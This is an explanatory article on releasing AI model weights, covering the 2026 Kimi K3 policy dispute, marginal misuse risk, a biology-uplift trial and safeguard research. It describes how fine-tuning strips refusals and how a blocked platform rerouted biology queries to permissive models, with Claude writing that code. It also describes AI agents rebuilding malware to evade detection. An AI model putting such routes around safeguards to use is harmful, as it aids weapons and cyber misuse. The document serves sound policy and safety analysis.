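# Openness and control in releasing AI models: access, misuse and the discovery of flaws after release

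## What releasing a model means, and what the dispute is about

Releasing an AI model means giving people outside the company that built it some form of access. This can range from a trial with a few chosen testers to publishing the model for anyone to copy, which cannot be undone. People disagree about how widely developers should release powerful models, because wider access makes misuse easier but also lets outsiders find flaws that the developer missed.

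A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have billions of weights, and the largest have trillions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or change the model without permission. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This uses much less computing power than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes, while someone else might fine-tune the same model to stop refusing requests for malware.

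Refusal of that kind is a safeguard, a measure meant to stop harmful use. Developers train some safeguards into the model and place others around it, such as filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A jailbreak is any way of getting past them. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is the model together with its interface, filters and logs, and treats safety measures as a property of the system. The distinction matters when someone downloads the weights, because they get the model without the developer's filters.

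People can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or a partner, and its weights stay private. ChatGPT and Claude run on closed models. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. "Open source" is a stricter term, which Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves for models released with their training data and code as well, so that others can replicate them. OLMo, from the research institute Ai2, meets this definition. The Chinese Kimi and GLM models do not, and Nvidia's Nemotron models fall in between because they come with much of their data but not all. Journalists and politicians often call all open-weight models "open source".

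The term "open source" comes from software and fits models badly. Basdevant and colleagues ask whether a model's source code would be its training data, its weights or something else. Short of retraining, no method of removing one piece of information from a trained model is as simple as deleting a line from a program.

### The grades of release

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ordered releases into six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable and fully open. Along this gradient outside audit becomes easier and control of risk becomes harder. Staging is really a matter of timing, though, and a developer can restrict either a service or a download to approved people. For the question of who controls what, the grades sort better like this:

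| Grade of release | Who can inspect the model | Who can change it | Who can monitor its use | Who can repair it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Developer's staff | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Vetted access | Chosen outsiders, within agreed limits | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer, user by user |
| Public service | Any user, through queries only | Developer | Developer | Developer, for all users at once | Developer |
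| Fine-tuning through a service | Any customer, through queries and training runs | Customers, on a copy that the developer hosts | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone with the hardware | Whoever runs each copy | Each holder, for that copy only | Nobody |
| Weights with data and code | As above, and the training data and code too | As above, and anyone able to retrain it | Whoever runs each copy | Each holder, for that copy only | Nobody |

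While a developer keeps a model for internal use, the public knows only what the developer chooses to show. Solaiman gives Google's Imagen and DeepMind's Gopher as examples, and points out that developers can cherry-pick demonstrations of such systems, for instance by showing pictures of animals but none of recognisable people.

Under vetted access, only people or organisations that the developer has checked can use a model. This works best while the model stays on the developer's machines, because the developer can then withdraw access at any time. Vetting people before they download the weights is weaker, because little stops them from sharing the file. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 went more smoothly. The company published four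 sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest, and studied possible harms with outside partners during that time.

A public service lets anyone use the model through a website, an app or an API (an interface through which other programs send requests). *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the operator of an API can authenticate users, limit how much they ask and block them at any time. The operator can also replace the model without notice, which lets a developer fix a flaw overnight but leaves outside researchers unsure whether the model they tested last week is the one running today. Some services also let customers fine-tune a copy that stays on the operator's computers. Fine-tuning can override safeguards even on a closed model, and even when the customer means no harm.

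Once the weights are released, control passes to whoever has a copy. A developer that learns of a flaw can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it. A hosting platform can take the file down, which makes it harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies. Publishing the data and code as well changes little about control, but it lets outsiders study what the model learned from and gives them the means to build a similar one. Solaiman's example is BLOOM, a language model that more than a thousand researchers developed in the open.

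The sharp divide is therefore between downloadable weights and other forms of access, and recent policies treat the two separately. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a policy under which releasing the weights of its strongest models and offering those models on its website and API will be separate decisions, Inc. Russia reports. China's draft export controls of October 2026 could cover the weights of the most advanced models without restricting API access, according to Shivam (2026) in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*.

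Not everyone who can download a model can run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, needs at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips even at a reduced precision of one byte per weight. Those chips cost about $200,000, not including servers. At the same precision, a model with 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 35 such chips. Most people who use a very large open-weight model will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor its customers. This is a weak check, because a customer whom one host turns away can try another, an organisation with money can buy the chips, and smaller models run on a personal computer.

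### Misuse, flaws and vulnerabilities

Arguments about release often conflate three different problems. One is misuse, the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, which doesn't require any defect in the model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, disclosed in 2026 that some users had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the company could see this, ban the accounts and strengthen its safeguards because the model ran on a closed system.

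A flaw is a defect in a model or its safeguards that can cause harm, intended or not. The security firm Mindgard found one when it jailbroke Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Mindgard told Moonshot about the flaw but had not heard back when CBS News reported the jailbreak. Even a quick reply would not have changed the copies people had already downloaded.

A vulnerability in the world is a weakness that a model helps someone find in something other than the model itself, such as a bug in a bank's server software. The model may be working exactly as its developer intended. Whether the discovery does harm or good depends on who makes it and how fast the software's maintainers can fix the bug.

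These three problems can occur in the same incident. A criminal might exploit a flaw in a model to jailbreak it, then misuse the model to find a bug in a bank's server. But each problem needs a different remedy. The AI developer can respond to the misuse by closing the criminal's account and to the flaw by changing the model, while the bank's bug needs a patch that the developer may have no part in. Evidence that openness helps with one of these problems is not evidence that it helps with the others.

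### The dispute of July 2026

The release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, turned a long-running argument into a public quarrel. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and promised to release its 2.8 trillion weights on 27 July. In blind tests by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred it to every leading US model for building the visible part of websites, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026).

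Moonshot released the weights on the promised day with a 47-page technical report. It attached its own licence terms, which are a developer's private conditions of use, not a government licence. According to the Indian Express, the main term requires any business that sells access to models and earns more than $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

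K3 worried US officials for two reasons. It was cheaper than competing American models, and US companies were already moving to Chinese open-weight models. Officials also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot had attributed K3's gains to changes in its architecture and denied that they came from distillation. Axios's *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that a joint British and American government evaluation found K3's cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, so the alarm was not based on measured hacking ability.

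The US government had considered restricting Chinese models before K3. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List in 2025, which would in effect have cut off US access to their models without a government licence. The White House also considered an order that would let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. Officials who feared these plans would hurt innovation stopped them. The plans came back after K3, and officials also considered banning US cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to a New York Times report cited in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

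Silicon Valley protested, and the administration backed off. Its August AI framework left open models alone after their release, according to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026). By mid-October, Washington had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026).

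#### The industry letter

The best-known protest was an open letter of 24 July, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first signatories were Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, and by August the list had grown to about 270 names, not including Anthropic.

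Most of the letter is about economics. It argues that open weights let a start-up or university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. It says they also create competition among the companies that develop and host models, and free customers from depending on a single supplier.

On safety, the signatories concede that developers cannot control weights once they are published, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition for two reasons. First, attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Second, keeping a model closed does not by itself make it safe. Intruders can breach closed models, the models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and having only a few of them creates single points of failure. By contrast, a broad community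 can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and improve it, as happened with open-source software.

The letter uses "vulnerabilities" in two senses in this argument. When it discusses defenders, the context is cyberattack, and the vulnerabilities are at least partly in the world's software. When it discusses the research community, they are flaws in the models. Using one word for both makes it easy to miss a difficulty. Finding a flaw in a model requires access to it, but removing the flaw from every copy requires the control that the letter has just conceded is gone.

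#### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on 27 July in a post on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. In his view, banning American businesses from using open-weight models would address neither of the dangers that worry him. The first is that an authoritarian government builds the most powerful AI and uses it for military superiority or repression, which it could do without publishing anything. The second is that somebody misuses a powerful model for a cyberattack or a biological attack, or that the model itself is seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursues ends its makers did not intend. He argued that open weights make the second danger worse, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to them and nobody can withdraw them,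 but that the people to fear are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

He proposed instead to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, to act against industrial-scale distillation, and to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt. He conceded that the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

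#### Who stands to gain

Both camps had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to run open models, and publishes its own models. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) notes that the chief executives of Microsoft and Palantir had argued publicly that models run in customers' own data centres would help control AI costs. Moonshot also had reason to release K3's weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that demand for K3 overwhelmed Moonshot's computing capacity within three days, so the company stopped taking new subscribers. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers Moonshot had no capacity for.

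On the other side, cheap open models threaten the prices that Anthropic and OpenAI can charge, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. Amodei admitted that a ban would shield US companies but said this had never been his goal. Two of the three measures he favours would nonetheless slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware, for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that he thinks many of the safety views are genuinely held but the companies are also commercially vulnerable. That seems the fair reading of both camps, though it doesn't show which is right. OpenAI acted with both camps, signing the letter while also, according to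 the New York Times report, pressing for restrictions on Chinese rivals.

#### Where the two texts part

The letter and the reply agree on more than the dispute around them suggests. Both say that open weights widen access, increase competition and give customers more control. Both accept that a developer cannot take back published weights. They also agree that the law should address illicit distillation through targeted measures rather than a general ban on open models.

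They disagree over whether openness helps people build safeguards and whether wide access to a capable model favours defenders over attackers. Amodei rejects both claims and writes, "It seems at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true." His example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The letter's case for defenders concerns cybersecurity and never mentions biology, so each side could be right about its own field.

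Amodei also overstates the letter's claims. He describes it as saying that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. The letter says that openness "may be" among the most important paths to safety, and it never claims that defenders gain more than attackers.

Without the exaggeration, the two sides still disagree about what to do before anyone knows how risky a model is. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", so anyone who wants to restrict a model would first have to show that it does harm. Amodei wants mandatory tests first to determine the risk, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model. Neither text includes a measurement of the marginal risk of K3 or any other model, meaning the risk its release adds to what people could already do with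 existing models and tools. Both sides concede that a release can't be undone, which is some reason to test before publication, since the developer can't act on a harm that appears only after the weights are out. How strong a reason it is depends on whether the two disputed claims are true.

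## The argument that open access enables misuse

People who want to keep the weights of powerful models private often argue that once anyone can download such a model, criminals and hostile governments will use it. The full argument has five premises.

1. The model gives real help to someone trying to cause a serious harm.
2. That person can remove the model's safeguards.
3. Nobody can monitor the copies or withdraw them.
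4. The people who would do the harm lack an equally good alternative.
5. Defences do not close the gap in time.

If all five premises are true of some harm, publishing the weights makes that harm more likely or more severe. This doesn't settle whether to publish, because the argument leaves out the benefits of release to everyone else. The argument also has to be made separately for each harm, rather than for open models in general, because a premise can be true of faked photographs but false of viruses. This section assumes that a determined person with the weights can remove the safeguards, which is a technical question with its own experiments.

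### Marginal risk, worked through for one threat

A model that repeats an encyclopaedia article about a dangerous virus adds almost nothing to anyone's power to do harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for assessing marginal risk around this point. An analyst compares open-weight models with closed ones, or with older technology such as web search, in six steps and one threat at a time. They applied the steps to sexual images of real people made without consent:

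| Step | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out | Individuals, and groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, alter pictures of people they know or of public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | People have long used Photoshop for this. By 2020, users of one Telegram bot with simpler technology had made over 100,000 such images of women |
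| 3. Describe the defences without open models | The older software already runs on ordinary devices, so defences act on distribution: platforms can take images down, and the non-profit Stop NCII coordinates removal |
| 4. Gather evidence of what open models add | Users can fine-tune a model to depict one particular person, and others can then use that version without any skill. Guardrails are easy to get around. Several real cases had already caused harm |
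| 5. Judge how easily new defences could respond | Nobody can realistically stop the spread of models that run on a phone or laptop. Action against versions built for this purpose, and against the images, is feasible |
| 6. State the uncertainties and assumptions | Models already public will stay in use even if future ones have strong safeguards, and offenders can move to small, anonymous or encrypted platforms |

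Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of this harm and that defending against it looked hard. They reached the opposite conclusion about automated searches for software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had tools for that, defenders could use the same tools on systems they knew better, and there was no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully. They reached that second conclusion in February 2024, on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

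The method also helps explain why experts didn't address each other's arguments. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier analyses of misuse, on threats from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six were incomplete and that different analysts had covered different steps. An analysis that skips the existing risk or defences may still be right, but it can't show on its own that open models made anything worse.

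Later figures on child sexual abuse images fit the verdict on sexual images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, finds such material online and works to get it removed. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, 14% more than in 2024, according to IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). In the first half of 2026 they identified 6,310 AI-generated images, 40% more than the 4,512 found in all of 2025, as Pandey (2026) reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. The half-year comparison leaves out videos, which had risen from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025.

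These totals cover images from every kind of AI system, open or closed. They also depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The charity suggests there that the spread of open-source video models in 2025 may have contributed to the rise, but not all of the growth can be attributed to open release.

The evidence linking offenders to open models comes from what analysts see on offenders' forums. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), openly available models remain the "tool of choice" because they run on the offender's own machine, accept any request and have no meaningful moderation. On one dark-web forum in December 2025, analysts found 202 fine-tuned models on offer, some trained on pictures of known victims. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because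 a company could trace the activity to a person.

The ban is unusually direct evidence that closed models are not an equally good substitute for these offenders, who could try to trick one but choose not to because somebody might be watching. The same may not be true of casual offenders, such as the schoolboys in Spain who used a "nudify" app on girls as young as 11. A UK bill that was close to becoming law in March 2026 takes the route to defence that Kapoor and colleagues thought feasible. It would criminalise making, possessing or supplying a model built to generate images of child sexual abuse.

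### The objection that total risk climbs unnoticed

Old image models stay in circulation, which complicates the idea of marginal risk. If thousands of people already have a model that can make harmful images, the next model adds little risk by comparison. Each release in a series could look harmless beside the one before while the total risk keeps rising.

Suppose a regulator permits any release that raises the risk of some harm by less than 10% over the previous release, and each new model raises it by 5%. Every model would be permitted, and after ten releases the risk would be 1.05<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.63 times its starting level, without anyone having to decide whether a 63% increase was acceptable. Competition makes this worse, because each developer can cite a rival's model as proof that its own adds no further risk.

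The arithmetic is correct, but it uses a moving baseline, and an analyst can choose a fixed one. Kapoor and colleagues describe existing risks and defences as they would be without any open models, and they allow other baselines, including hypothetical ones. Against a fixed starting year, the tenth model in the example shows the full 63%.

Comparing a new model with those already released is still useful to a developer deciding about one release. The developer controls only what that release adds, since keeping the eleventh model private would not recall the first ten. Regulators, who make rules for all developers, need the fixed baseline because a rule that covers the whole series can limit the total. The objection is therefore sound against regulators who judge each model only by its predecessor, but it does not show that a single developer is wrong to ask what its own model would change.

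Both comparisons are hard to make. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that the results are hard to interpret without a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish. A fixed baseline also gets more speculative each year, because nobody can observe how much fraud or hacking there would be today if developers had stopped publishing weights in 2023. Kapoor and colleagues also note that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of.

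### How much help a model gives

A capable model can't do an attacker's laboratory work. Kapoor and colleagues cited two early studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet, and they doubted that information was the main obstacle. Testing this required having people do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with their safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) switched off. Over eight weeks in the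 summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to deliver genes. Four people in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference well within chance. No single task showed a statistically significant difference across all participants either, though cell culture came close, with success rates of 68.8% in the AI group and 55.3% in the internet group (P = 0.059).

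Other measures favoured the AI group slightly. Its members finished the cell culture about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks after the trial and estimated that AI assistance multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

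The chat logs help explain the small effect. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and novices had no way to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from a description.

The trial offers only weak reassurance. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people finished that they calculate they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial was easier than the real task in some ways, since participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory and never joined the tasks into one continuous project. It was harder in others, since they had only four hours' training in using the models and could work only during set sessions. The models have also improved since the trial. Hong and colleagues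 caution against reading the result as an estimate of the worst case.

The trial tested only closed models, but with the classifiers off, participants were in much the same position as someone with downloaded weights. The result is therefore relevant to open models of similar ability. The premise that models from mid-2025 give novices real help has modest support at best.

Novices are only one kind of attacker. Zhang argues that developers should specify which attackers they are worried about before running a test, and proposes describing them by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A trial on undergraduates does not show how much a model can help trained virologists, who need less help but can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it could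 not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction.

AI's help is easier to see in hacking, because all the work happens on computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Russian-speaking spies had AI agents check whether security products could detect their malware, and rebuild it until the products no longer could. The spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In another, criminals broke into a software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

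Anthropic estimates, without a comparison group, that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes the attacks as cheaper rather than new. Cheaper attacks still do serious harm when they reach hundreds of organisations, so the premise looks much stronger for hacking than for biology. But these attackers used Claude, and whether open models could have done the same for them depends on how far behind those models are.

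### What a lag of months is worth

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines scores on many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 it reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, a gap similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind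 on an index of cyber capability in October. The gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, but it is hard to tell because AISI and Epoch AI use different tests.

Some analysts think such figures make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't tune their models to, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch's general index, the lag would be closer to eight months than four. The post also notes that private benchmarks could overstate the gap if the people running them use hosting companies that serve degraded versions of open models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, criticizes the standard tests for running models in very simple setups, without the coding software they are trained to work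 in. The lag is probably between three months and a year.

The abilities of today's closed models will therefore probably be available to attackers without supervision within a year. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability. When GLM-5.2 appeared in June 2026, the security-testing company XBOW said it was not a new Mythos but would have been one if released six months earlier, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond model restrictions*. By AISI's measure, someone who downloaded GLM-5.2 that month had roughly the hacking ability of a leading closed model from around the start of 2026, when the operations in Anthropic's report were beginning.

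Keeping a closed model under control therefore gives defenders time to prepare, and how much this helps depends on how long they need. Suppose they need D months after a capability first appears in a closed model, and open models match it after L months. Attackers can then use open models for D − L months before defenders are ready, or not at all if D is smaller than L. With a lag of four to seven months, a patching campaign that takes three months finishes before open models catch up, while one that takes a year leaves attackers five to eight months. A vaccine that takes three years leaves them 29 to 32 months, so the lag makes little difference. This calculation assumes that defenders start work as soon as the closed model shows the capability, and that nobody misuses the closed model in the meantime.

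The same lag can therefore be nearly adequate for software and nearly useless for biology. Even for software, the margin has shrunk since 2025. AISI warns that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users. He agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which urged organisations in June 2026 to prepare. His conclusion follows for capabilities that open models already have, but restricting access to newer ones can still be worthwhile if it gives defenders a few useful months to prepare.

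If the developer of what would be the best open-weight model keeps the weights private, the lag L grows only until somebody else publishes an equally capable one. The premise that attackers lack an equally good alternative is therefore strongest for a model well ahead of every other open one and weakest for a latecomer. Kimi K3 was in between. The British and American testers found it well behind the newest closed models in hacking ability but ahead of GLM-5.2.

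### Recorded misuse of closed models

Judged by the number of detailed case reports, closed models would look more dangerous than open ones. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign had used Claude to carry out attacks autonomously. Anthropic wrote that by September 2026 every class of attacker it investigated was working this way, and free software such as PentAGI now gives anyone who downloads it much of the same automation.

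The September report also describes the five cases of possible biological weapons work that Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists involved intended harm or that the cases are signs of an imminent attack. The cases are more useful as evidence of what a company can do when it controls the model.

The most serious case began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military research institute on how mutations make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models. Claude wrote much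 of the code for this change.

In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked such work, so the researcher used two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models mainly gave clerical help with study design and data analysis. The classifiers were less of an obstacle in the remaining cases. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 spend about an hour drafting a complete grant application on how the virus family that includes smallpox escapes the immune system. Two projects on toxins also went ahead largely unhindered, because they looked like the drug research that the classifiers are meant to allow.

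Control over the model therefore let Anthropic see what was happening, interrupt it, and push some users towards weaker models. The publisher of an open model can do none of these things, but Anthropic's ability to do each of them was limited. Criminals who had stolen a customer's access key used Claude for about three weeks. A weapons group in Yemen built simulation software that no longer depends on Claude. A Chinese researcher working on software to target air defences ran a model on his institution's own network alongside Claude, and nobody outside the institution could monitor or withdraw that model.

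It is harder to tell whether closed models are safer overall, since nearly all of these records exist only because the models were closed. If the same people had run downloaded weights on their own machines, no company would have had an account to investigate. A service may have a long list of incidents because it attracts a lot of misuse or because its owner looks hard for it. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The figures include every kind of policy breach, and the almost eightfold rise could come from more users, more abuse or better detection.

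A short list of detected misuse cases is equally ambiguous. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and points out that they have extra safeguards. The safeguards may have worked, but attackers may also have hidden their activity better or seen no need for the strongest models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in crediting its safeguards, although it also published many cases in which its controls failed.

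Two cases support the view that closed models are safer, because in both, control changed what people did. Offenders on the forums that IWF watches avoid cloud services because they fear being traced, and the bird flu researcher settled for weaker models. The chikungunya platform is evidence against that view, since its users moved to another company's model. Anthropic does not say whether that model was open or closed, but a closed service with loose safeguards can undo a strict one's controls as easily as an open model can.

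A better comparison would start with the harm and trace it back to the model. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) comes closest to this, because its analysts start with the images they find and can sometimes tell from the metadata which model and fine-tuned add-ons produced them. But offenders can remove the metadata, and a stolen database usually contains no similar evidence of which model was used to steal it.

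## Whether safeguards can survive the release of weights

The misuse argument assumes that a determined person with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. This is true of the safeguards that most developers use today. Some researchers are therefore trying to build models that lack dangerous knowledge, so that an attacker gains less by removing the safeguards.

### Why filters and refusals don't bind someone with the weights

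Filters are separate from the model, so someone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave the filters out. Concordia AI and Z.AI (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, still see some value in publishing filters with the weights, because the filters help prevent accidental misuse and deter unsophisticated attackers. Concordia AI is a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI develops the GLM models.

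A model learns most of what it knows during pretraining, when it processes a vast body of text. The developer then trains it further on examples of requests it should decline. This refusal training alters the weights, but it changes how the model responds and leaves its knowledge largely in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 description of fine-tuning as a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. Anyone with the weights can train the model further, which can undo the refusals.

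Other methods, known as unlearning, try to erase the knowledge itself after pretraining, but so far they have mostly hidden it. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report that researchers who propose a defence often claim it withstands training on thousands of harmful examples. When other teams test these defences, the best withstand several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's fluency and general knowledge.

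In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper counted some 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately stripped of safeguards, so most people who want such a model don't need the skill to make one. Concordia AI and Z.AI likewise point out that a professional team can strip a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. Casper and colleagues concede that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, and that the realistic aim is to make this laborious. But making it laborious protects the public only if nobody who does the work shares the result.

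### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

The most direct alternative is to delete dangerous text before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group that led the best-known experiment with this approach, starts from the intuition that even a fully jailbroken model is of little help if it never learned the dangerous facts.

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. About 91% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. The rest went to a small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, which separated documents about sensitive biology from those that only shared its vocabulary. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed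 to train the model. The team also tried a stricter version that skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged.

They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They measured dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology and bioterrorism. Experts had written these questions to be harmless but to serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models scored low on them and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, more than ten times what the best defences added after pretraining could withstand.

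The main gap in filtering training data is that a model can still use the missing information if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues found this when they included the information in a filtered model's prompt, as a search tool might. A second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text, helped against this. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied documents.

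It is also uncertain how far the result extends to stronger models. The team trained its unfiltered model only until it answered half the test questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. Casper and colleagues write that larger models, which learn more from each example, might need more extensive filtering. Nobody yet knows how readily a model can work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. The filter also erred on the side of deleting too much, so it removed a lot of harmless biology.

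Withstanding ten thousand steps of attack also gives only limited protection. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable text could be harder than paying for the computing, but they say it is unclear whether that would delay an attacker for long.

Later work makes attacks more expensive. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical text as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered it out of the training data and periodically interrupted pretraining to make the model worse at predicting it. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore normal performance as with filtering alone. If attacking a filtered model costs tens of dollars, a twentyfold increase would bring that to hundreds or perhaps a couple of thousand. This would deter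 a casual user but not a government or a criminal group, although attacking a larger model would cost more.

### Training the knowledge into a part that can be removed

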